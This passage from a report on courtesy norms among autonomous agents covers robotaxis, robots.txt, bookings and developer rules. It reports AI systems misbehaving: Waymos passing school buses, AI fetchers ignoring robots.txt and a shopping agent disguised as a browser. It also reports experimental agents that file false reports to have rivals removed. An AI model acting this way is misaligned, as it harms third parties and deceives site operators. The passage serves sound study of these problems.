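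Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, it released software that predicted other road users' intentions differently. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on to get out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

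Education Week (2026) reports that the Austin school district's bus cameras recorded 23 illegal passings by Waymos, some of them after the recall. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, and any before August must have had a cause other than the new software. On 6 November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the incidents reported to the regulator had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. These counts leave out the times a Waymo waited properly, so they don't give a failure rate.

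Later that month, Waymo issued two more recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, says each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871. One recall concerns cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed them by hand. The other concerns closed freeway lanes, with eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Rivers also describes a separate incident in which a Waymo drove onto the shoulder and tried to overtake a rolling roadblock that police were using to hold back traffic.

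A person who did that would be jumping the queue. The Waymo may have failed to recognise what the police were doing. These cases also broke rules that the authorities enforce, rather than courtesy norms. Courtesy requires the same skill, though, because a driver who waves another through is also replacing the usual order with a gesture.

Crash statistics look much better for Waymo. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found Waymos had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

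The intersection figure makes it unlikely that Waymos were recklessly forcing their way through junctions. But it covers only the first 56.7 million miles, and the company had passed 100 million by December 2025, so much of the more assertive driving probably came later. Crash records also can't show who had to wait, so a car that always pushes in at the last safe moment could have an excellent record.

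### Taking advantage of cautious cars

In theory, drivers who can recognise a car that always yields will go first whenever they meet it. Waymos are easy to recognise, and Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) looked for this behaviour in recordings that Waymo had released to researchers. For *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, they searched 25,906 scenes, each about nine seconds long, for human drivers changing lanes in front of another vehicle, and measured the gap between the two vehicles as the driver moved in.

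| | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Lane changes | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

Drivers typically left about two metres less space in front of a Waymo, and the difference remained among vehicles travelling at similar speeds. This is the largest field measurement of its kind cited here, and it fits the idea that people take advantage of cautious cars. However, the tightest gaps were rarer in front of Waymos, which would be unexpected if drivers were bullying them.

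Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may squeeze in front of a Waymo either because they know it won't speed up or honk, or because they have noticed that it brakes reliably, which makes a smaller gap less dangerous. Waymos also follow other cars at a greater distance, which may change where people can move in. The recordings don't show what drivers intended.

The paper also argues that drivers closed in on Waymos faster, but it contradicts itself about which vehicle was moving faster, so that evidence isn't usable. The totals also don't show whether drivers cut in more often on Waymos or on human-driven cars, because each scene has one Waymo and may have many human-driven cars. If there were ten in each scene, a car would have moved in front of each one, on average, less than half as often as in front of the Waymo.

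Waymo's dataset dates from 2021, before the company made its cars more assertive. Newer recordings could show whether drivers leave more room for cars that give way less readily.

Several earlier studies that Alhuraish and colleagues review also found that people drive differently near automated cars. In a 2022 field experiment, Soni and colleagues found that drivers accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely, and attributed this to the automated car's defensive driving. Two other studies found that people follow automated cars more closely than they follow human drivers. Following closely may be unsafe or unpleasant, but it doesn't take anyone's turn.

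Pedestrians can also take advantage of a car that always yields. If enough of them do, the car never gets anywhere, which engineers call the freezing robot problem. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, the researchers therefore programmed their car to hold its speed some of the time. Twenty-seven people each crossed in front of it 20 times. The pedestrians went first in 57% of the contested moments, but this figure is weak evidence of who would normally win, because the experimenters kept moving the car's starting point to keep the contests close.

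The car moved at only 0.2 metres per second, and the pedestrians behaved as if a collision would be no worse than a three-second delay. A person on board could also stop the car at once, and had to do so three times. That is a small number of incidents, but in each one the pedestrian said they had deliberately tested this person and wouldn't have been so aggressive without the safety feature.

These studies measured how people treat automated cars, but none checked how the same drivers treated other people. To show that a norm has changed, researchers would need to find out whether people who often meet robotaxis also become less courteous to each other. A driver might cut in front of Waymos every day and still let neighbours merge. The remote-driving experiments found that people didn't readily start yielding again after their automatic steering was gone, but those participants had used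 the machine themselves, and only for a few minutes.

### Robotaxis that meet each other

Encounters between robotaxis from different companies are closer to those between agents that serve different principals. Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox all now run robotaxis in Austin. In October 2026, passers-by there filmed a standoff between one car from each company, which Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, calls the first three-way showdown. Herger says this happened because developers trained the cars to cope with erratic human drivers, and other robotaxis are erratic in different ways.

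凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a user-uploaded article on a Chinese news site, describes a standoff between a Tesla Cybercab, a Zoox and a Waymo on a narrow street with parked vehicles on both sides. The person filming said the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab repeatedly backed up to make room, without breaking the deadlock. According to the article, the companies' cars cannot communicate with each other, whereas human drivers would settle the matter with a look or a wave.

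This is the narrow bridge from the game of chicken, with software driving every car and a custom that one of them backs up. All the cars lost time. If the description is accurate, the Cybercab tried to follow the custom, but one car yielding wasn't enough, because the others had to recognize that it was yielding and respond.

Having the same operator doesn't always prevent standoffs either. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) describes another one, which began when a Waymo turned into the wrong lane. But people rarely film robotaxis that pass each other smoothly, so a few clips can't show how common standoffs are.

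### Why a fleet differs from separate owners

A company with many cars has a reason for restraint that a single owner lacks, because some of the people its cars delay will be its own customers. Suppose a robotaxi saves its passenger 5 seconds by pushing in, but delays other cars by a total of 20 seconds. If the company's cars make up 5% of the traffic, its own fleet loses only 1 of those 20 seconds on average, so pushing in still saves the fleet time overall. The fleet would lose time overall only if its share of traffic were above 5/20, or 25%.

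Robotaxi fleets are far from that size in most places. Waymo's Austin fleet has about 250 cars across 140 square miles, according to the Chinese article, or fewer than two per square mile. So Waymo's interest in its own traffic flow is probably a weak restraint for now.

Regulators have more influence. After the freeway incidents, California banned Waymo from all of the state's freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Saving a few seconds per trip could not make up for that. Anyone who sees a Waymo cut someone off also knows which company to complain to, whereas a human driver who does the same is soon gone and hard to identify. Even if each car meets mostly strangers, the fleet deals with the same city repeatedly.

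How courteously a fleet drives can also change quickly. A single software release introduced the school-bus fault across Waymo's fleet, and Waymo installed the fix in every affected car in less than two weeks. People who share the road have to notice such changes for themselves. Marc Schreiber, the pedestrian in Bindley's crosswalk example, was surprised and guessed that Waymo had reprogrammed the cars.

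These pressures make robotaxis a poor guide to how separately owned agents would behave. A closer test would be privately owned automated cars whose owners could each choose how assertively their car drives. It would be harder to hold one company responsible for the result, and each owner would bear almost none of the delay their car caused.

### Routing apps and side streets

Routing apps fit the question better in one respect, because an app gives each driver a route for that driver's own trip. The people these routes harm are often not on the road. A shortcut through a residential street may save a driver three minutes, but the app minimises travel time, which doesn't include noise outside someone's bedroom or a child's safety on the way to school. Many drivers once stayed on the main road because they didn't know the shortcut, which may have looked like courtesy to the residents. Now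 the app shows them the shortcut, so that reason for staying on the main road is gone.

Officials in Leonia, a New Jersey borough beside the approach to the George Washington Bridge, blamed navigation apps for sending commuters through the town whenever the main roads were jammed. In January 2018, the borough closed about 60 streets to non-residents during rush hours and threatened to fine drivers who ignored the ban. A judge struck down the ban later that year.

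The ban shows how strongly a town can react, but not how much traffic the apps caused. Some commuters would have found the side streets anyway, and traffic counts don't show which drivers are following an app. A good study would measure how traffic on a street changed after an app began recommending it, and compare that with the change on a similar street the app didn't recommend. To find out whether a courtesy norm had weakened, researchers would also have to ask drivers whether they used to avoid such streets out of consideration for residents.

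Leonia banned outsiders from driving through the borough rather than asking them to stay away, so the change also affected drivers who didn't use an app.

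## AI agents on websites and in other shared queues

Since 1994, website owners have been asking crawlers, the programs that index the web, to stay away from certain pages. That year, as Zyte's *75% of the web uses robots.txt* recounts, the Dutch software developer Martijn Koster proposed that sites list these requests in a text file called robots.txt. Any well-behaved crawler would read the file and follow it, but a crawler that ignored it could still open every page. Zyte, which sells scraping tools, finds the file on three in four of the world's top sites.

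Robots.txt is close to a courtesy norm between machines. People followed it for decades before AI assistants existed, operators give something up by complying, and a site can check its server logs for violations. Many newer bots fetch pages for one particular user, so robots.txt offers a rare chance to see what happens to an existing norm as agents loyal to individual users spread. Unlike in a queue, the main beneficiary of a bot's restraint is the site rather than another waiting user.

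### What a site can ask for

A short robots.txt file might look like this:

```
User-agent: *
Crawl-delay: 10
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

In the first three lines, the site owner asks bots in general to wait ten seconds between visits and to keep out of the drafts folder. In the last two, the owner asks GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training material, to stay off the whole site. A bot that waits ten seconds between visits can open at most 8,640 pages a day, so it would need nearly six days to copy a site with 50,000 pages. The request to wait never became part of the official standard, so even a bot that follows the standard may not recognise it.

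Compliance was voluntary, but search engines and websites both benefited from cooperating. According to TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025), Google sent sites 454 human visitors for every 100 visits by its crawler in the second quarter of 2024, and 312 a year later. In that later quarter, Google sent 831 human visitors for every one who came from an AI application. TollBit sells tools that control and charge for AI bots' access to websites, so it has a commercial interest in publishers worrying about those bots.

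A delay between visits suits a crawler with no deadline much better than an assistant whose users are waiting for answers. If 1,000 people ask the same assistant about one site in the same minute, and its bot waits ten seconds between visits, the last person waits more than two and a half hours. If the bot doesn't wait, the site gets 1,000 visits in a minute, even though each user causes only one.

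A developer can avoid some of this conflict by keeping a copy of each page for a while. In TollBit's tests, ChatGPT reused a copy for 30 minutes, Gemini for 15 minutes and Claude for more than 16 days. If all of an assistant's users shared a copy for 30 minutes, the assistant would need to open that page no more than 48 times a day. Users would see a page up to 30 minutes old, which matters for a live football score but hardly at all for a recipe.

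### The argument that an agent is like a browser

A user-triggered fetcher is a program that opens a web page because a user asked an AI system for something. OpenAI's is called ChatGPT-User. OpenAI's documentation used to apply robots.txt settings to ChatGPT-User as well as to its other bots, but the company removed the wording that covered ChatGPT-User on 9 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. OpenAI now explains, "Because these actions are initiated by a user, robots.txt rules may not apply."

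Google similarly distinguishes automatic crawling from fetches that a user requests. It says its common crawlers always respect robots.txt when they crawl automatically, but its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules" because a user requested the page. These fetchers include Google Site Verifier, which site owners use to prove that a site is theirs. Ignoring robots.txt is hardly rude in that case, because the person requesting the fetch usually wrote the file.

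Google added Google-Agent to the list on 20 March 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). AI agents built on Google's systems use Google-Agent to browse pages, click buttons and fill in forms for their users. According to TollBit's *Google Just Told the Web What's Coming* (2026), the reasoning is that an agent needn't check robots.txt because a person's browser doesn't check it for the same errand.

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, takes the same position, but Anthropic said in February 2026 that all three of its bots respect robots.txt, including Claude-User, which opens pages for people using Claude. An assistant can therefore work without ignoring the file, and ignoring it is the developer's choice. Users probably don't know that developers have this choice.

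Anthropic's policy may put its users at a disadvantage. In the first half of 2026, TollBit found that 26% of North American sites and 9% of European ones disallowed Claude-User, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*. Someone whose answer is on one of those sites might do better with an assistant that ignores robots.txt. Gabriel and colleagues expect this kind of competitive pressure, but the figures don't show whether anyone has switched assistants because of it.

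*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* gives the fullest defence of the view that people entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an authenticated agent in their place. On this view, the agent needs no new right, because it exercises one the user already has. Blocking it also hurts people who could otherwise have an assistant compare prices, cancel subscriptions or dispute charges, tasks that mainly wealthy people can now pay someone to do.

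This argument is about rights, but people are often entitled to do things that are discourteous, such as staying ahead of someone with one carton of milk when they have a full trolley. People may also do more through an agent than they would themselves. In an example from TollBit, a user asks for the best laptop deal and the agent visits 50 review sites. Few people would open that many, so the agent is in some ways more like a crawler than a browser. Google describes fetchers as typically making a single request, which fits a tool that checks one page better than an agent that spends an hour shopping.

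### Load and lost income

Publishers object that when an assistant reads a news article to answer someone's question, that person may never visit the site. The publisher then can't show them an advertisement or offer them a subscription. Digiday's *AI licensing deals, protection measures aren’t slowing web scraping* reports TollBit's finding that the click-through rate from AI tools to publishers' sites fell from 0.8% to 0.27% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025. Publishers with licensing deals had higher rates, but theirs fell too, from 8.8% in the first quarter to 1.33% in the fourth.

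The same publishers pay to serve the bots. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TollBit counted one AI visit for every 31 human visits, up from one for every 50 in the second quarter. On these figures, AI bots made up only about 3% of visits, so lost income was probably a bigger threat to the average publisher than crowded servers. But the count leaves out agents that look like human visitors, and a short burst of traffic can be much heavier than the average. *AI Bots Keep Overloading Servers. Should Website Owners Keep Paying?* (Montti, 2026) describes a 300% surge in automated traffic that brought site owners no new revenue.

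Agents acting for users cause only part of this load. Fortune (2026) reports the security firm HUMAN Security's finding that crawlers collecting training data still accounted for 67.5% of AI-driven traffic. Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown by 7,851% in a year, but from a small base. The mix varies by site. On national news sites in the second quarter of 2025, TollBit counted almost five visits to answer users' questions for each visit to collect training data.

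Websites that block AI bots may also lose human visitors. According to PPC Land, researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who used robots.txt to block AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The drop appeared in data on people's browsing, so it wasn't just a fall in bot visits. If the blocking caused the drop, many crawlers must have obeyed robots.txt, since a file that every crawler ignored could hardly have reduced readership.

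### How often bots comply

Compliance with robots.txt is hard to measure from server logs because they record the pages a bot visits but not the pages it skips to obey the file. Researchers can work around this by changing a site's robots.txt rules and observing how bots respond.

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested how 130 bots that gave their names responded to different versions of the robots.txt file on their university's websites. The test ran for 40 days in early 2025, and one version asked bots to wait between visits. Bots complied less often when the requests were stricter. Some types, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file.

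This pattern resembles people who are courteous only when they give up little by it. Waiting a few seconds slows a crawler down, but staying out means going without the pages. The bots that never checked for the site's request can't have chosen to ignore it, because their operators didn't build them to check. This has the same effect on the site as a deliberate refusal, but it might be easier to fix.

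The results come from one institution and predate OpenAI's change to its documentation. They show that many bots were already disregarding the norm. They cover all kinds of bots, most of which weren't acting for a particular person, so loyalty to users can't explain all of the disregard.

TollBit has the longest series, but its figures don't all measure the same thing.

| Period | What TollBit counted | Result |
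|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | Share of AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt | 3.3% |
| First quarter of 2025 | Share of AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt | 12.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Share of AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt | 13.26% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Share of AI bot scrapes that bypassed explicit restrictions | 30% |
| First half of 2026, European sites | Share of identified page-fetching bots that reached disallowed pages | about 15% |

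The 13% and 30% figures are for different quarters of 2025, so they don't conflict. The latest figure, 15%, covers only Europe and counts bots instead of requests, so a single bot could make most of the forbidden visits and still count once. It therefore doesn't show that compliance has since improved.

Even the rise from 3.3% to 30% doesn't measure how much the bots changed. Suppose a bot ignores robots.txt and divides its visits equally among 100 sites. If 13 of them disallow it, 13% of its requests are bypasses. If 17 more sites then disallow it, the figure rises to 30%, although the bot's behavior hasn't changed. Publishers were taking more steps against AI bots during this period, so some of the increase may come from more sites disallowing them. Whatever the cause, TollBit counted more than 26 million bypasses in March 2025 alone.

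ChatGPT-User had the highest rate of forbidden visits in the fourth quarter of 2025, at 42%. OpenAI changed its documentation on 9 December, about three weeks before the quarter ended. Unless nearly all of the forbidden visits came in those three weeks, many happened while the documentation still applied robots.txt to ChatGPT-User. The change looks more like an acknowledgement of the bot's existing behavior than the start of new behavior.

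In the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User, Youbot and ByteDance's Bytespider each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them in their robots.txt files. TollBit counts every visit to a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the operator has said about its policy. PPC Land warns that a bot may have few recorded bypasses because few sites have written rules for it, rather than because it follows them. This applies to Claude-User in Europe, where few sites disallow it.

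Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* reports that bots follow robots.txt much more often, 98.5% of the time across more than 5,000 websites. But that figure covers all bots. Conventional search crawlers and crawlers for search marketing make up over 40% of the traffic, while AI assistants make up 3.8%. If assistants ignored the file on 42% of their visits, that would be only about 1.6% of all bot visits, so the two companies' figures could both be roughly right. Known Agents sells a tool that writes robots.txt files for websites, so it has an interest in showing that the files work.

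The measurements suggest that older kinds of bots mostly kept the norm while many AI bots didn't. The evidence that loyalty to users caused the difference is weaker. Claude-User serves individual users, yet its policy is to comply, and Bytespider was among the worst offenders even though ByteDance uses it mainly to gather data for itself. Loyalty to users did give OpenAI and Google a respectable reason for an exemption, which a company collecting training data would find harder to claim.

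### Bookings and tickets

A restaurant that releases its tables at noon relies on the effort of booking to limit demand. Suppose 400 people care enough to be at their screens then to try for 40 tables. One in ten will get one. If agents can do the waiting, another 1,600 people who were only mildly interested may tell theirs to try, and the chance of getting a table would fall to one in 50.

Nobody in this example has jumped the queue or taken more than one table. When people had to wait at a screen, more tables were left for those who badly wanted one, such as a couple celebrating an anniversary. But the wait also favoured people who were free at noon, so a nurse on shift might reasonably think an agent makes booking fairer.

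An agent booking dinner for its user needs only one table that evening, so it becomes a nuisance mainly if it holds several while the user decides. A resale bot, such as the ticket-buying software that Gabriel and colleagues mention, will take as many places as its owner expects to sell.

Legislators have mostly targeted resale. New York's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, which took effect in 2025, stops outside services from selling or listing a restaurant's reservations without its agreement. The US Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 is broader, banning people from bypassing the technical controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits or the order of an online queue. It has no exception for buyers who want to attend the concert, so a fan's agent could break the same law as a reseller's bot if it bypassed the queue instead of waiting its turn.

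Some agents work inside an ordinary consumer browser, and TollBit says their visits look the same as a person's in a site's logs. A restaurant can see that someone made a reservation within a second and cancelled it later, but it may be unable to tell whether that was a diner's assistant or a reseller. Complaints like Signorelli's about cancelled AI bookings are plausible but hard to check without better identification.

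Restaurants can discourage agents from holding extra tables by charging a deposit, which replaces some of the effort that booking used to take. If each booking requires a $10 deposit that the diner gets back only by turning up, holding five tables and using one costs the diner $40. The deposit works whether or not the agent is considerate, but it is harder on people with less money, just as waiting at a screen was harder on people with less time.

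### The cap on new papers

People can also overwhelm a shared service by using AI to do more work themselves, without sending an agent anywhere. On arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before journals have reviewed them, volunteer moderators check submissions. Papers used to take so long to write that most authors couldn't submit very many. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and that its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

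From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and called the cap a stopgap. Submissions still rose to 42,152 that month, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026). A limit on each person doesn't limit the total if more people submit. If arXiv made no exceptions, at least 21,076 people submitted papers in October. The total might have been higher without the limit, so the increase doesn't prove that the cap failed.

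Researchers have an old but rather weak courtesy norm against splitting their work into more papers than it deserves. When each paper took months, authors didn't need to think about moderators. AI made thin papers easy to produce, and authors who would never jump a queue may not have noticed that they were making the moderators' queue longer. The same may be true of many people behind the surges at public offices documented by Schmitz and colleagues.

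A cap limits the number of papers regardless of their quality. A scientist who finishes three careful papers in October has to hold one back, while someone with two worthless ones can post both. Co-authors can also divide the submissions among themselves, so a group of five could still post ten papers a month. An author who considered the moderators would have looked at the quality of each paper.

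### From requests to enforcement

Websites are now replacing requests with controls that bots can't simply ignore. Cloudflare, a company whose network stands between visitors and more than 20% of web domains, sorts crawlers by what they do. Search crawlers collect pages to answer questions later, Training crawlers gather material for building models, and Agent crawlers act in real time for a person. On 15 September 2026, Cloudflare began blocking Training and Agent crawlers by default on pages with advertisements, for domains new to its network. Site owners can override this default.

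Cloudflare reasons that an advertisement shows the owner wanted a person to see the page. This rejects the comparison between an agent and a browser, at least on pages with advertisements, because an agent can load an advertisement without anyone looking at it. The rule also applies however well an agent behaves. Claude-User and ChatGPT-User both fit the description of an agent, so a bot that has always followed robots.txt can be blocked along with one that hasn't, and Anthropic then benefits less from following it.

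All such controls depend on knowing who is visiting. Google publishes the network addresses that Google-Agent uses, and PPC Land's *Google-Agent joins the crawler list as AI browsing gets an official identity* describes the name the agent gives to each site. Google is also testing a way for agents to prove their identity cryptographically. But an agent that identifies itself is easier to turn away, so a site can refuse an honest agent and let a disguised one in.

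Disguising an agent is also risky. Amazon accused Perplexity of making its Comet shopping agent look like an ordinary Chrome browser, after warning the company at least five times from November 2024. In March 2026, a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction that barred Comet from Amazon's site. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* interprets the case as a sign of an emerging rule that an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform. Under that rule, a user couldn't authorise an agent to use a site that had refused it, and the browser argument would lose most of its legal force.

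American courts have sometimes treated heavy automated traffic as a form of trespass. In 2000, a court ordered the auction aggregator Bidder's Edge to stop crawling eBay with a crawler that generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. Such cases remain rare because the site has to show harm. That is difficult when thousands of users' agents each make a few visits, even if their combined load is far greater than one crawler's.

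Some sites charge bots instead. TollBit runs a paywall for bots, which they encountered about 360% more often in the second quarter of 2025 than in the first. Cloudflare first let sites charge AI companies for each visit, then moved in July 2026 towards paying publishers when an answer uses their content. Payment for use addresses lost income better than a courtesy could, because the publisher's income no longer depends on readers following a link. It does little for a site with no articles to sell, such as a clinic whose appointment page is slow because agents keep checking it.

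*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* proposes that agents should identify themselves and their purpose, that platforms should disclose how they treat agents, and that platforms should address specific harms by the least restrictive means available. For an overloaded clinic, that would probably be a limit on how often each patient's agent can check for appointments. The clinic would in effect enforce the old request to wait between visits, and agents that kept to the limit could still book.

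## Developers' rules and tested remedies

A website can set limits only on its own pages, while the companies that build AI models can influence how agents behave everywhere. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long description of the behaviour they want from their models, and both companies ask them to consider people other than the user.

### Anthropic's rules for Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Claude's principals are Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users. Claude doesn't have to follow anyone else's instructions, but it should still consider other people's interests.

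In a negotiation, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests. Suppose Claude is helping Rita, the sushi lover, agree on a restaurant with Robert. Claude shouldn't falsely tell Robert's assistant that Robert's favourite Italian place is closed, but it doesn't have to argue for Italian food, because that is his assistant's job.

Under the rule for other AI agents, Claude should be courteous to them if they "maintain basic courtesy also", and can treat an agent with suspicion if it is clearly adversarial. This reciprocity is milder than in the driving model, where one missed turn ended the arrangement permanently. Consideration for people does not depend on courtesy in return. An agent may be rude without its user knowing, so Claude can be wary of the agent and still treat the user fairly.

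A courtesy rule that depends on how other agents behave works only if the agent judges them correctly. In Anthropic's test of conflicting instructions, agents quickly mistook each other for deliberate opponents. Such an agent could treat courteous agents as enemies and still appear to follow the rule.

The passage on negotiation covers only people taking part in a conversation, so it doesn't cover a stranger hoping for the same table. Claude's more general aims do extend to strangers, since it should avoid broader harms and usually put ethics ahead of helpfulness if the two conflict. But a single discourtesy does little harm, and Askell and colleagues want Claude to give operators more benefit of the doubt when an instruction could do less harm. A booking company that told Claude to hold tables at three restaurants while a customer decided would have a plausible business reason, and Claude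 might well comply.

Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. They make an exception where the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model. Courtesy may be such a case, because if an agent gave up its place to anyone who sounded desperate enough, other agents would soon learn to sound desperate. But a rule against ever giving up its place would be wrong in a real emergency.

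### OpenAI's rules for its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included the goal of preventing "serious harm to users or others", but losing a place in a queue would rarely be that serious. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version that organises the rules around five values. One of them is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also made following social norms a default.

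OpenAI's rule about following local norms is closer to a rule about courtesy than Anthropic's passage on negotiation, because it can apply to people the agent never talks to. An agent that followed it would queue or take turns wherever people do. But if enough agents from other companies stopped waiting their turn, waiting might no longer be the norm, and the rule would then require less of OpenAI's agents too.

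A default is normally what a model does unless someone entitled to change it says otherwise. OpenAI describes faithfulness to human intent as the foundation of its approach, so a user who wants a pushy agent may be able to get one. The default probably matters most for the many users who never think about the people their agent is competing with.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new spec broadly similar to the old one. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Courtesy raises many such cases. People normally queue, for example, but it may be unclear how this applies to an agent that checks a clinic's appointment page every minute. Companies also disagree about specific norms, such as whether robots.txt applies when a bot fetches a page for a user.

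### Rules and behaviour

A developer's models may not always follow its published rules. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude might not always live up to their document. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as similarly admitting that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

OpenAI has measured how closely its models follow the Model Spec as a whole. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These figures cover everything from safety to tone, so a model could score high and still be inconsiderate to strangers. All three models came out before OpenAI added the default on social norms.

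Researchers could test whether the new default has any effect by giving agents a user to serve when places are limited and other people are already waiting. They could compare a model trained on the rule with an earlier one, and check whether a mild request such as "I really need this one" makes either model jump the queue.

### A legal duty of loyalty

Companies can rewrite their own rules, and their interests differ from their users'. In *Designing Loyalty*, an August 2026 policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King argue that the law should therefore require companies to be loyal to the people who use their agents.

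Genasci Smith and colleagues use Amazon as their main example. In April 2025, Amazon introduced an agent that buys products from other websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026, it made the agent part of Alexa for Shopping, which also uses a shopper's purchase history and preferences. The agent could steer shoppers towards Amazon's own products or those of its advertisers. Genasci Smith and colleagues say users don't learn how it weighs those products against others.

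They argue that telling users about the conflict of interest wouldn't be enough, because users can't see the options the agent passed over. They want the law to treat developers and deployers as fiduciaries, who, like trustees, must put someone else's interests ahead of their own. The case is strongest in areas such as finance and healthcare. In June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner proposed a related bill that would ban agent providers from benefiting themselves at the user's expense. As of August, it was still a discussion draft.

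Such a duty deals with conflicts between a company and its user, whereas courtesy is about conflicts between the user and other people. Resolving the first kind could make the second worse. For example, a company that wants to stay on good terms with restaurants might tell its agents not to hold spare tables. A user who lost a table as a result could complain that the company had put its relationships with restaurants first.

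Genasci Smith and colleagues limit the duty to the task the user delegated. Someone who asks for a dinner reservation hasn't authorised the agent to do whatever might benefit them. But this limit doesn't settle how hard the agent may push to get the reservation. The law usually sets further limits for human fiduciaries. For example, a lawyer has to fight for a client but may not lie to the court. Legislators could similarly require agents to be honest with third parties and respect queues, which would resemble Anthropic's rule for negotiations.

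An agent can also act in someone's best interests without taking every small advantage. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect standards that users hold but don't mention. Many people would be embarrassed to learn that their assistant had pushed in front of someone, so an agent that waits may be doing what they want. The experiments on delegation suggest that not everyone would want their agent to wait.

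A provider's own users can also have conflicting interests. If 1,000 of them want the same 40 restaurant tables, the provider can't get a table for each of them. A law firm can often avoid such a conflict by turning a client away, but a popular assistant can hardly do that whenever too many users want the same tables. The provider might draw lots among its users, which would be fair to them but wouldn't help diners who use another assistant or none.

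### Reporting and removing offenders

Legal duties and developers' rules work only if someone enforces them. In most of the fishery experiments, agents could complain about overfishing but couldn't stop it. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report each other. A report could lead to the offender's removal, and removed agents earned nothing for the rest of the run.

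The tests ran over 15 rounds in three simulated settings. In one, marketing agents competed for votes on a social media platform, and in another, chatbots competed for users. The third was a version of the fishery with 4 to 20 agents and an initial stock of 3,000 fish. Each agent had its own reward, and its instructions included norms such as a ban on deceptive claims or a requirement to fish sustainably.

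Half the agents in each group were designed to misbehave. Some had extra training on bad advice and insecure code, which is unrelated to fishing or marketing but tends to make models misbehave more generally. Others were told to win at all costs, and some of those were also given hints or direct orders to abuse the reporting system. Of these agents, the ones told only to win most resemble an agent that is single-mindedly loyal to its user.

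Ye and Steinhardt first removed every agent that anyone reported. Among the marketing agents and chatbots, those with the bad training soon filed false reports against competitors, without having been trained to. The system then removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. Fishery agents with the same training mostly filed accurate reports. The difference makes sense for selfish agents, because removing an overfisher leaves more fish for everyone else, while an agent competing for votes benefits from removing any rival.

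The fishery went wrong in a different way when the bad agents were told to win at all costs. They reported others so freely that the system removed most agents within three rounds. A user who gives such an instruction might not expect their agent to accuse innocent people's agents.

### Making false reports costly

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four ways to make the system harder to abuse. The simplest was to have a small language model check each report before removing anyone. This filtered out many false reports, but agents could file another one in the next round without penalty. A harsher version also removed any agent whose report failed the check, so good agents were sometimes removed for honest mistakes.

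The other two methods gave each agent a reputation for accurate reporting. In the basic version, an agent that has filed v accurate reports and f false ones has a reputation of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. When an agent reports another, the system adds the reporter's reputation to the accused agent's suspicion score and checks the accused once that score reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to start a check, while reports from an agent that often lies count for less.

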